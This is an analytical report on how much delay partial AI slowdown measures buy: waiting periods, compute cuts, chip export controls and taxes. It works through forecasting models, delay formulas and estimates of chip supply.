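# How many months partial AI slowdown measures buy, and what those months are worth

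## What a month of delay means

Partial slowdown measures are rules or voluntary commitments that hold back some part of AI development and leave the rest running. For example, a government may stop the sale of advanced chips to another country, or a company may wait some weeks before it lets a new model work on the next one. Supporters mostly argue that such measures delay dangerous systems, which gives researchers and governments time to make those systems safer or to prepare for them. People have to estimate how many months a measure gains, because no one can observe the same years both with and without it.

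The size of these estimates became the subject of a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Claude developer Anthropic, wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it bought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He added that developers would have to use the time to advance alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, among them a speed limit on AI that improves its own successors. Two days later, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the mechanism he had in mind, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model in its own research.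 In their simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and they concluded that his proposals in their current form "would not buy an extra year or two".

The two claims don't contradict each other because they are about different things. Amodei said what a year or two would be worth, but not that a waiting period alone would provide that much time. Gould and Bostock worked out how much delay the waiting period would produce and left open whether a year or two would be enough. They also specified which capability they were timing, whereas "critical levels of capability" could refer to several capabilities that might arrive many months apart.

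### Two dates for one milestone

From here on, delay means the time between when an AI capability would have arrived without a measure and when it arrives with the measure in place. A delay figure is meaningless without both a milestone (a defined level of AI capability) and a counterfactual (what would have happened without the measure).

The choice of milestone can double the estimated delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of the 60-to-90-day wait using the model of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. He assumed, generously by his own account, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Under those assumptions, the wait delays one milestone by about 2 months and a later one by about 3.5 to 5 months.

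Several AI milestones come up often in this debate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the equivalent for research as a whole. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Superintelligence comes later still, and *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

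Zvi Mowshowitz lists several other end points under the heading "Time Until What?", including the first large impact in the physical world and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. People may care most about delaying the point of no return, but it is nearly useless for measuring delay because they could pass it without noticing.

The counterfactual is a bigger problem than the milestone, because once a measure is in force, only the date with the measure can be observed. The date without it has to be forecast, and forecasts change. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that SAR would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a remark that thezvi quotes.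 The baseline moved by about three years in three months, far more than any delay claimed for a waiting period. Some of the error cancels because a delay is the difference between two dates, though how much cancels depends on the kind of measure.

### What sets the pace

A frontier model's training run occupies a great many chips for weeks or months. The model's capability depends on training compute, the number of operations in the run, and on software efficiency, the capability each operation yields. The product of the two is effective compute. A run of 10²⁷ operations with methods twice as efficient as last year's has the same effective compute as 2 × 10²⁷ operations with last year's methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that software efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, a modelled figure based partly on comparing models within two families,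 Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

Better algorithms come from research, which takes labour, compute and training data. People think of a change, write the code, and run small experiments to see whether it is worth including in a large training run. AI systems now do part of this labour, and they run on compute too. A developer's R&D compute is therefore all the compute it uses for training runs, experiments and AI research agents, as opposed to serving customers. Using AI in research also creates a feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement, in which a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one.

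It is hard to tell which input caused a change of pace, even from inside a company. The most thorough attempt so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data to find out why the company's models had begun to improve faster. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they ruled out more computing power as the cause. They found that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but that none of these could explain why it lasted.

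Each measure acts on a different input. Chip export controls reduce the compute that a country's developers can buy. Compute quotas reserve a minimum share of a company's compute for customers or safety research, which leaves less for R&D. Waiting periods delay the use of the newest model in research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a stricter version, in which companies could do research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A single-company pause stops one developer's training while rivals continue. Release reviews delay a finished model's public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count them as pacing, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before.

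### Two yardsticks

Measuring how far off a milestone is requires a scale, such as METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* gives a general form of the definition, in which an AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds on average at 80% of the tasks that take humans an hour. The horizon has tended to grow by doubling, so analysts usually plot its logarithm.

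The horizon is easy to picture but hard to connect to a milestone. Lifland and colleagues used it to set the amount of effective compute an Automated Coder would need, and they acknowledge its weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the two assumptions lead to very different dates.

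The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index built on the same principle: the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Because the method estimates abilities and difficulties together, it can compare models that have not been tested on the same questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, scores about 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5, from August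 2025, scores about 150.

Neither scale covers everything AI does. In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four metrics and found it in three: the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. These three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and where companies have concentrated their training. The fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a straight line. A slowdown measure that appears to delay AI by six months on the ECI could cause a longer or shorter delay in work that is harder to check.

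### Three shapes of delay

Suppose the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year and a milestone lies 30 points ahead. (The 30 is an assumption, because no milestone in the AI Futures list has an agreed ECI score.) Without any slowdown measure, the milestone arrives in 24 months. The table shows the effect of three measures on this milestone and on one 60 points ahead, which would otherwise take 48 months.

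| Measure | Arrival, 30 points ahead | Delay | Arrival, 60 points ahead | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop for three months | 27 months | 3 months | 51 months | 3 months |
| Half speed throughout | 48 months | 24 months | 96 months | 48 months |
| Half speed for one year | 30 months | 6 months | 54 months | 6 months |

The complete stop is a one-off shift that moves every later date by the length of the stop. Half speed throughout is a lasting lower rate, and its delay grows with the distance to the milestone. With a slowdown factor of *k*, a stretch that would have taken *D* months takes *kD*, so the delay is (*k* − 1)*D*. Half speed for one year is a temporary lower rate. In that year the frontier gains 7.5 points, and the remaining 22.5 take 18 months at full speed. A measure that lasts *T* months causes a delay of *T*(1 − 1/*k*), however far off the milestone is, as long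 as the measure ends before the milestone arrives.

A measure that halves the speed of progress can cause a delay of six months or four years, depending on how long it lasts and how far ahead one looks. Lifland's figures for the waiting period, about 2 months for SAR and more for the later TED-AI, fit a lasting reduction in speed.

A steady 15 points a year is a simplification, and with AI speeding up research it may be a poor one. But the delay calculation doesn't require a steady pace. If the pace depends only on how capable the models already are, then under a measure that halves it, progress follows the same path, accelerations included, but takes twice as long. A year of the measure still delays progress by six months. This no longer holds if progress also depends on how much time has passed, for example because new chips keep arriving while training is paused. Developers can then make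 up part of the lost time.

How fast AI would have progressed without a measure greatly affects the delay from a lasting slowdown but not the delay from a short stop. Anthropic's models gained roughly 15 points a year until October 2025 on the company's own version of the index. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), puts the yearly gain since then at about 29 points, based on METR's chart. At that rate, the 30-point milestone arrives in a little over 12 months, or just under 25 at half speed throughout. Half speed therefore delays the milestone by about a year compared with the faster trend, but seemingly by less than a month compared with the old trend, which put it at 24 months. The three-month stop delays it by three months on either trend.

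### Measured, modelled and guessed

Some figures in this debate are measurements, such as an AI model's test scores, a count of chips, or the recorded late start of a training run. Others are modelled and are only as good as the model's assumptions. Others are guesses, sometimes by very well-informed people. A delay can never be purely a measurement, because one of its two dates is when the event would otherwise have happened. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a postponement of at least six weeks. Those six weeks are a recorded fact about one training run. How much later SAR arrives as a result has to be modelled, and the answer could be far from six weeks.

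Problems arise when a number's status changes as one author cites another, as happened quickly with METR's finding about Anthropic. METR fitted a trend to real test scores and found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the passage reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. 凤凰网 notes that other assumptions about how hard the test questions are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

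The estimated rate of progress also depends on the date at which the analyst lets the trend bend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* covers an earlier set of Anthropic's own estimates. Using the same scores, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the bend is at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at Opus 4.6, one model later. The second slope rests on a very short stretch of data and probably deserves little weight, but it shows how much the analyst's choice can affect a measured rate.

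METR then guessed that perhaps 80% of the current speed-up comes from AI doing research. Lifland and colleagues took 80% of the extra 0.9 to get a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. They kept only the runs of their model that matched 1.7 in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027 for SAR. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. They say they wrote the post quickly and that it may contain errors. A reader who sees only "February 2027" could easily miss that it relies on a guess. Outsiders cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

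Those candidate dates for a world without any measure are more than a year apart, while Lifland attributes a delay of two to five months to the waiting period. He describes his figures as medians of wide distributions. The 126 days that Gould and Bostock report come from the same AI Futures Project model, so the agreement with Lifland's figures is not an independent check.

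## From less computing power to slower progress

The delay from export controls and compute quotas depends on how much having less compute slows progress. Researchers have modelled both a developer whose compute grows more slowly than before and one that suddenly loses nine tenths of its R&D compute.

### When compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker built a model of slower growth in November 2025, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. It has two equations. One ties METR's time horizon, *Y*, to effective compute:

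*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Here *C* is the compute a developer spends on training, *A* is its software efficiency, and *F* is any smooth function. The other equation, which comes from the economist Charles Jones's model of how research produces ideas, describes how fast software efficiency improves:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*b*) × *E*^λ

*E* is the compute spent on experiments, and λ measures how much adding more of it helps. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so a larger *b* means each further percentage gain takes more research. The equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial, because compute is the only limit on research in the model.

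Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software efficiency, which is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^*b*. If experiment compute grows steadily, this rate settles at λ/*b* times the growth rate of experiment compute, where the numerator and denominator grow equally fast. Because compute has been growing quickly, the rate settles within months.

The time horizon grows at γ times the combined growth rates of *C* and *A*, where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% and the software stays the same. If training and experiments keep their shares of R&D compute, this becomes:

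growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/*b*) × growth of R&D compute

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would instead double every fourteen.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried to check whether γ is constant. If it is, the log of the horizon plotted against the log of training compute should form a straight line for models built with the same software, with the same slope for every family of models. They tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which come in several sizes. For some points they inferred the horizon from other benchmarks, and for Llama they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. They gave each combination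 of model family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope fitted to all 30 points then explained about 91% of the remaining variation (a shared-slope R² of 0.906).

The line flattened for the largest models. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the biggest model had less data for its size than an efficient run would use. The researchers therefore replaced the actual compute with the compute an efficient run would have needed to reach the same training loss, and R² rose to 0.949. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged software gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

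This is fairly thin support. It comes from two model families, and a straight line would also be consistent with any other theory in which γ is constant. The researchers do not call it decisive. Their estimate that software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year uses the same slope and has a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to about 37-fold.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumes that spending then keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. On that path, compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028 and then slows. In this forecast, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone is further off, so more of the progress toward it has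 to happen after compute growth slows.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two commercial reasons to expect the slowdown in this forecast, which no government causes. Investors prefer to scale up in steps of about tenfold and look at the returns each time, and lead times are getting longer. The same equation would apply if a limit on chips caused the slowdown.

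Two of the assumptions look shaky, and the researchers tested both. Developers also hire people, so slower compute growth might delay progress less than the equation implies. When human researchers are added to the equation, weighted according to estimates for OpenAI and with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The flattening at the top of the line matters more. A curve with diminishing returns to compute fits the data slightly better (R² 0.972), and with that curve the delay for one-week tasks rises from the main forecast's two years to seven.

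A larger problem is that the model leaves out AI that does research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker say their result holds only if there is no software-only singularity, meaning recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating without extra compute. They started from a horizon that doubled every seven months, but in January 2026 METR revised its measurements and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The AI Futures Project cited the revised series as one reason Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

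A faster trend alone does not refute the equation, since compute might also have been growing faster. But METR's assessment of Anthropic ruled out extra computing power as the cause of the speed-up there, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which the horizon can accelerate for long only if compute does. The 2033 date now looks too late. The equation may still describe reasonably well how much progress slows when compute growth falls, as long as AI systems do only a modest part of the research.

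A one-off loss of compute causes a limited delay if growth then resumes. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a developer's total R&D compute grows at that rate, falls by 90% once, and then resumes growing at the same rate. Compute returns to its old level in about 17 months (log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years). In this model, the developer ends up about 17 months behind where it would have been, and the gap stays that size. If the lost compute did not grow back, the delay would keep getting longer.

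### Cutting a stock and cutting a flow

Suppose a rule cuts a developer's R&D compute to a tenth of its previous level and holds it there. Any estimate of the effect depends on how effective compute responds to a sudden cut, which the usual formula predicts poorly.

Tom Davidson's framework for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, uses effective compute to estimate how quickly AI would go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual formula for effective compute, which multiplies compute by efficiency. Many forecasting models apply it to all the training compute a developer has ever spent, using today's efficiency. This shortcut matters little while compute grows smoothly, but a rule that takes away chips reduces only what the developer can spend from now on, and the developer keeps what it has already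 built.

A hypothetical developer has used 100 units of training compute at an efficiency of 1. Next year its efficiency will be 2, but a rule will cut its compute for that year from the 100 units it would otherwise use to 10. The table shows three ways to count its effective compute at the end of that year.

| Method | Now | In a year, no cut | In a year, with the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the stock: a tenth of all compute ever spent × today's efficiency | 100 | 400 | 40 |
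| Keep the stock: all compute ever spent × today's efficiency | 100 | 400 | 220 |
| Count the flow: each unit × the efficiency when the developer spent it | 100 | 300 | 120 |

Cutting the stock understates progress, because it leaves the developer weaker than it was before the rule, even though it still has its best model and can go on training it. If the stock is kept, the developer retains 40% of its normal gain, which is too much. The formula applies new software to old compute, as if this year's improvements had upgraded training runs that finished long ago. With the flow method, the developer gains 20 units instead of 200, a tenth of its normal gain. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues rebuilt the AI Futures Model to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly, partly to predict the effect of policies that reduce compute. The change also made their forecast of the later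 stages of AI progress somewhat slower.

### Why a tenfold cut slows progress about sixfold

Call effective compute *K*. Under the flow method it grows by *C* × *A* a year, where *C* is now the compute spent on training per year. The speed of progress is the relative growth rate of *K*:

*g* = *C* × *A* / *K*

On the day of the cut, *C* falls tenfold while *A* and *K* stay the same, so progress becomes ten times slower. It then speeds up, because software keeps improving and makes each remaining operation more effective, while *K* hardly grows. This continues until *K* grows exactly as fast as *A*. After that, progress runs at the speed of software research.

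Software research also slows, because it needs compute. The growth rate of *A* equals research effort divided by *A*^*b*, where *b* again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Let *R* be the size of the cut (10 here) and *f* the factor by which research effort falls. Usually *f* is smaller than *R*, because researchers can choose their experiments more carefully.

The slowdown factor *N* comes from comparing two developers, one with full compute and one with reduced compute, at the moment each reaches the same capability *K*.

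1. Both progress at the speed of their software research, so *N* is the ratio of their software growth rates. The developer with the cut has *f* times less research effort. It also has a different software efficiency, which makes the next idea harder or easier to find. So *N* = *f* × (its efficiency ÷ the other developer's efficiency)^*b*.
2. The formula for *g* fixes the efficiency ratio. The developer with the cut has *R* times less training compute and moves *N* times more slowly at the same *K*, so its software must be *R*/*N* times as efficient. It took longer to get there and had more time to improve its methods.
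3. Substituting gives *N* = *f* × (*R*/*N*)^*b*. Collecting the *N* terms on one side gives *N*^(1+*b*) = *f* × *R*^*b*, and therefore:

*N* = (*f* × *R*^*b*)^(1/(1+*b*))

The formula gives sensible results at the extremes. If ideas get harder to find extremely fast, software research hardly helps and *N* approaches *R*, the full factor of ten. If ideas do not get harder to find at all, *N* equals *f*, and only the loss of research effort matters.

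As an illustration, suppose research effort varies with the square root of compute, so that *f* = 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2, and suppose *b* = 1.25. These are convenient values, not estimates. Then *N* = (3.2 × 17.8)^(1/2.25), or about 6. At any given capability, the developer with the cut has software about 1.7 times as efficient as the other developer had at that capability, so its next improvement is about 1.9 times harder to find. It also has 3.2 times less research effort. Multiplying 3.2 by 1.9 gives the same factor of about 6.

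Simulations from July 2026 with the AI Futures Model, modified to count the flow, drew the uncertain inputs at random from the forecasters' ranges and gave a median slowdown factor of about 6, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. With every input at its median, the factor stayed between 5.2 and about 6 regardless of AI capability at the time of the cut. For a cut two years before the Automated Coder, the median drops to about 5, which makes sense because people still do more of the research at that point, and a cut in computing power doesn't reduce human labor.

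The figure of 6 compares a developer whose compute falls tenfold and stays there with an unusual baseline, a developer whose compute and staff stop growing at the same moment. Real developers keep buying chips, so a permanent cut would slow them by more than a factor of 6 compared with the growth people expect. The simulations also treat all training as one continuous run. If a new kind of model requires a fresh start, a developer with a tenth of the compute would have to retrain from scratch at a tenth of the rate, making the slowdown worse.

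With a lasting cut, the uncertainty in *N* makes the length of the delay very uncertain. Progress that would take 12 months with frozen inputs takes 72 months at a factor of 6, a delay of 60 months. The delay is 30 months at a factor of 3.5 and 84 months at a factor of 8. The dispute over the exact factor matters little for a cut that lasts only one year. By the formula for temporary measures, the delay is then 12 × (1 − 1/*N*) months, which is 8.6 months at a factor of 3.5 and 10.5 months at a factor of 8. The true loss during that year would probably be slightly higher, because progress starts out ten times slower and takes time to recover, though developers may make up some of it after the rule ends.

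### Where the inputs come from

Most of the spread in *N* comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving today. In the steady state, the growth rate of software efficiency equals the growth rate of research effort divided by *b*. For a given growth in effort, faster software progress therefore implies a smaller *b*, meaning that ideas are getting harder to find more slowly, and a smaller slowdown factor. The July 2026 analysis put software progress at perhaps tenfold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker had estimated 3.5-fold, from older models and with that very wide interval.

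The other important input is how much research slows when experiment compute shrinks. The AI Futures forecasters estimated this for *AI 2027* by polling AI researchers, whose answers imply that research speed varies with compute to the power of about 0.43. A tenfold cut would therefore make research about 2.7 times slower. Nobody has observed such a slowdown, since no leading AI company has run for a year on a tenth of its chips. The exponent is also unlikely to stay the same over so large a cut.

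The exponent should rise once AI systems do the research themselves, because a cut in computing power then removes researchers as well as experiments. One rough guess is that it would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The increase is small because AI researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, so losing some of them slows progress less than proportionately. The table applies the formula to a tenfold cut with three exponents and three values of *b*, all chosen for illustration.

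| Exponent of research effort on compute | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1.25 | *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 8.7 |

These nine values cover about the same range as the simulated 80% interval. Even with an exponent of zero, which means research needs no compute, the formula gives 3.6 for *b* = 1.25 because the developer still has to train its models on a tenth of the chips.

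*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) states that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One parameter is how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour and no extra compute, and its 90% interval runs from 2 times to 201 times.

### Does compute or labour limit AI research?

The central disagreement is about where *f* falls in that interval. It is small if clever researchers can make up for missing experiments, since a compute cut then has a limited effect on research, and close to *R* if every idea needs a large experiment.

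Economists describe such trade-offs with a function in which a parameter ρ sets how well one input can replace another. With equal weights on compute and labour, research output is proportional to (0.5 × compute^ρ + 0.5 × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ). When ρ is negative, the scarcer input is the bottleneck, so even infinite labour can speed up research by a factor of at most 0.5^(1/ρ) while compute stays fixed. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) calculates that at ρ = −0.4, a value Epoch AI had used, software progress can never go more than about 6 times faster than today. Economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 times to about 100 times. The AI Futures Model has a median ρ of about −0.155, near the end of that range with the highest ceiling.

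Those economic estimates may not carry over to AI research at all, because the main empirical study behind the discussion is about machines and workers in factories. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure the trade-off directly, with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline version, compute and labour are substitutes, so research could speed up a great deal without more chips. Its other version accounts for the size of the best models at the time, since an experiment near the frontier needs more compute each year. In that version, compute and labour are complements, so a shortage of chips could limit the speed-up.

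There are also reasons to doubt both results. The method uses what companies pay for researchers and compute, and assumes they spend on each in line with what it contributes. A company that spends far more on chips breaks that assumption if another doubling of its researchers would add more than another doubling of its chips, as some people suspect is true of Anthropic. Four companies are also a small sample, and their compute and staff mostly grew together during those ten years, which makes the effects hard to separate.

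The two versions differ on whether small experiments are enough. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* calls this a key crux because, if the benefits of the most important improvements appear only at large scale, research needs large amounts of compute however good the researchers are. In that case, a developer under a compute cap would have to give up its most valuable experiments first.

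Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expect something in between. They said that the time experiments take would constrain progress even with abundant AI labour. They guessed that progress might still go 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. They also listed ways to get more from the same chips, such as removing subtle bugs, stopping hopeless runs early, working at smaller scales, and choosing improvements that need no large run. A developer facing a cut in compute would look for the same savings, though it has probably made the easiest ones already, because compute was scarce before any rule.

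### Can software progress feed on itself?

The growth model rules this out and the AI Futures Model allows it, so they imply very different effects from compute limits late in the process. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If that number is above one, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, while below one the loop still adds speed, but each round is smaller and the effect fades unless compute grows. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* attributes this number to how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much parallel researchers duplicate each other's work. It also allows for a limit on software efficiency, with progress slowing as software nears it.

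The estimates for OpenAI that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used when they added human labour imply that doubling research input gives about 0.95 of a doubling in software efficiency, with labour accounting for two thirds of that input. Suppose that AI did all the labour and that doubling software efficiency let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling the labour would then give about 0.64 of a doubling in software efficiency, the next round would give about 0.4, and the gains would keep shrinking towards zero. This is a rough calculation from one company's figures, and it counts only the number of AI researchers, not any improvement in how good they are.

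*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* predicts that any such loop would come mainly from research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results, because a developer with little compute can still pick better experiments. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity, in which AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that even if AI has automated research completely, limits on how much work can proceed in parallel could still delay a singularity.

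The slowdown factor *N* compares two developers at the same capability, so a self-feeding loop does not change it as long as a cut in computing power reduces research effort by the same factor whether progress is accelerating or fading. The loop does change the length of the stretch that *N* multiplies. With Lifland's parameters, the late-2025 model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance that it follows within three. If a permanent tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of 6, a one-year stretch takes six years and a three-year stretch takes eighteen.

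## How long a limit on chips takes to have an effect

Most limits on chips reduce the supply of new chips, while those already in data centres keep working. The loss of compute therefore starts at zero and grows each month as the shortfall in new chips adds up. To cut a developer's compute to a tenth overnight, a government would have to switch off chips that are already running.

### Stock and production

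The world's AI compute is a stock of installed chips, and each year's production adds to it. Analysts count both in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. The counts are estimates from company reports and press coverage, and the top of most 90% intervals is about twice the bottom.

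By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The stock had tripled within a year. In Epoch AI's newest production estimate, which uses data to July 2026, the capacity that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

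Suppose the stock would grow by a factor *G* a year. If all production stops for *m* months, the stock stays where it is while the counterfactual stock grows by *G*^(*m*/12). The stock therefore ends up at

*G*^(−*m*/12)

of its counterfactual size. If only half of production stops, half of the growth still happens, and the share is (1 + *G*^(−*m*/12))/2.

When production grows at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, so 2.5 is a reasonable value for *G* over the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown faster than that since 2022, at about 3.3-fold a year. The table gives the stock at the end of a stop as a share of what it would have been without the stop.

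| Length of the stop | All production, *G* = 2.5 | Half of production, *G* = 2.5 | All production, *G* = 3.3 | Half of production, *G* = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% | 90% | 74% | 87% |
| 6 months | 63% | 82% | 55% | 78% |
| 12 months | 40% | 70% | 30% | 65% |
| 24 months | 16% | 58% | 9% | 55% |

Stopping half of chip production never reduces the stock of compute by more than half, however long the limit lasts. A full stop reduces it far more, and how long the effect lasts depends on whether chip makers keep expanding their factories during the stop. If they don't, and later resume growing from where they left off, a 12-month stop leaves the stock 12 months behind permanently. If they do, and afterwards produce as much as they would have anyway, the number of missing chips stays fixed and becomes a smaller share of the stock as it grows. With *G* at 2.5, the stock is back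 to 76% of the size it would have reached without the stop one year after a 12-month stop ends, and to 90% after two years.

### Why a tax shifts the curve

If a worldwide tax doubled the price of AI chips and buyers kept spending what they would have spent anyway, they would get half as many chips each year as they would have without the tax. The number they bought would still grow 2.5-fold a year because their spending would. The total stock of chips would eventually run about nine months behind where it would have been, which is how long a stock growing at that rate takes to double. Even a tax that raised the price tenfold would delay growth by only about two and a half years. To lower growth from 2.5-fold to twofold a year, the tax would have to raise the price by a further 25% every year, to about nine times the untaxed price after a decade.

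A one-time cut also delays growth by a fixed number of months, as with the developer that lost 90% of its compute once and stayed about 17 months behind. For the world's stock, this holds only if purchases shrink in proportion, for instance because owners pay for new chips with what the old ones earn. If a government destroyed half of all installed chips and factory deliveries continued as planned, the stock would recover to 80% of what it would otherwise have been after one year, and to 92% after two.

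The growth rate of the chip stock changes only if something limits the growth of production. Going by Epoch AI's figures, chip makers added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and would add about 33 million in 2026. If production then stayed at 33 million a year, the stock at the end of 2028 would be about 120 million instead of 345 million, and the gap would widen every year after that. Better chip designs would reduce this effect, since the same factories would make faster chips.

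### From lithography machines to data centres

Chip production depends on a chain of suppliers, and very few companies can do some of the steps. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it relies on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses these machines to make almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the calculating. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the logic. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the two. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The finished chips go into servers, which need data centres with enough power.

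Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A cap on memory or packaging would therefore limit the supply of AI chips almost directly. If a cap applied to advanced logic in general, AI companies could probably outbid the makers of phones and other devices for what remained. Banning only the newest chips would also have less effect than it seems, because manufacturers could make more of the older ones instead. A report by the think tank CNAS (2026) points out that older AI chips such as Nvidia's H200 compete for the same manufacturing capacity.

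### How long each control takes

Cutting off rented compute works fastest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists suspending cloud customers' accounts among the measures governments could use today, and a developer that rents its chips would immediately lose access to them.

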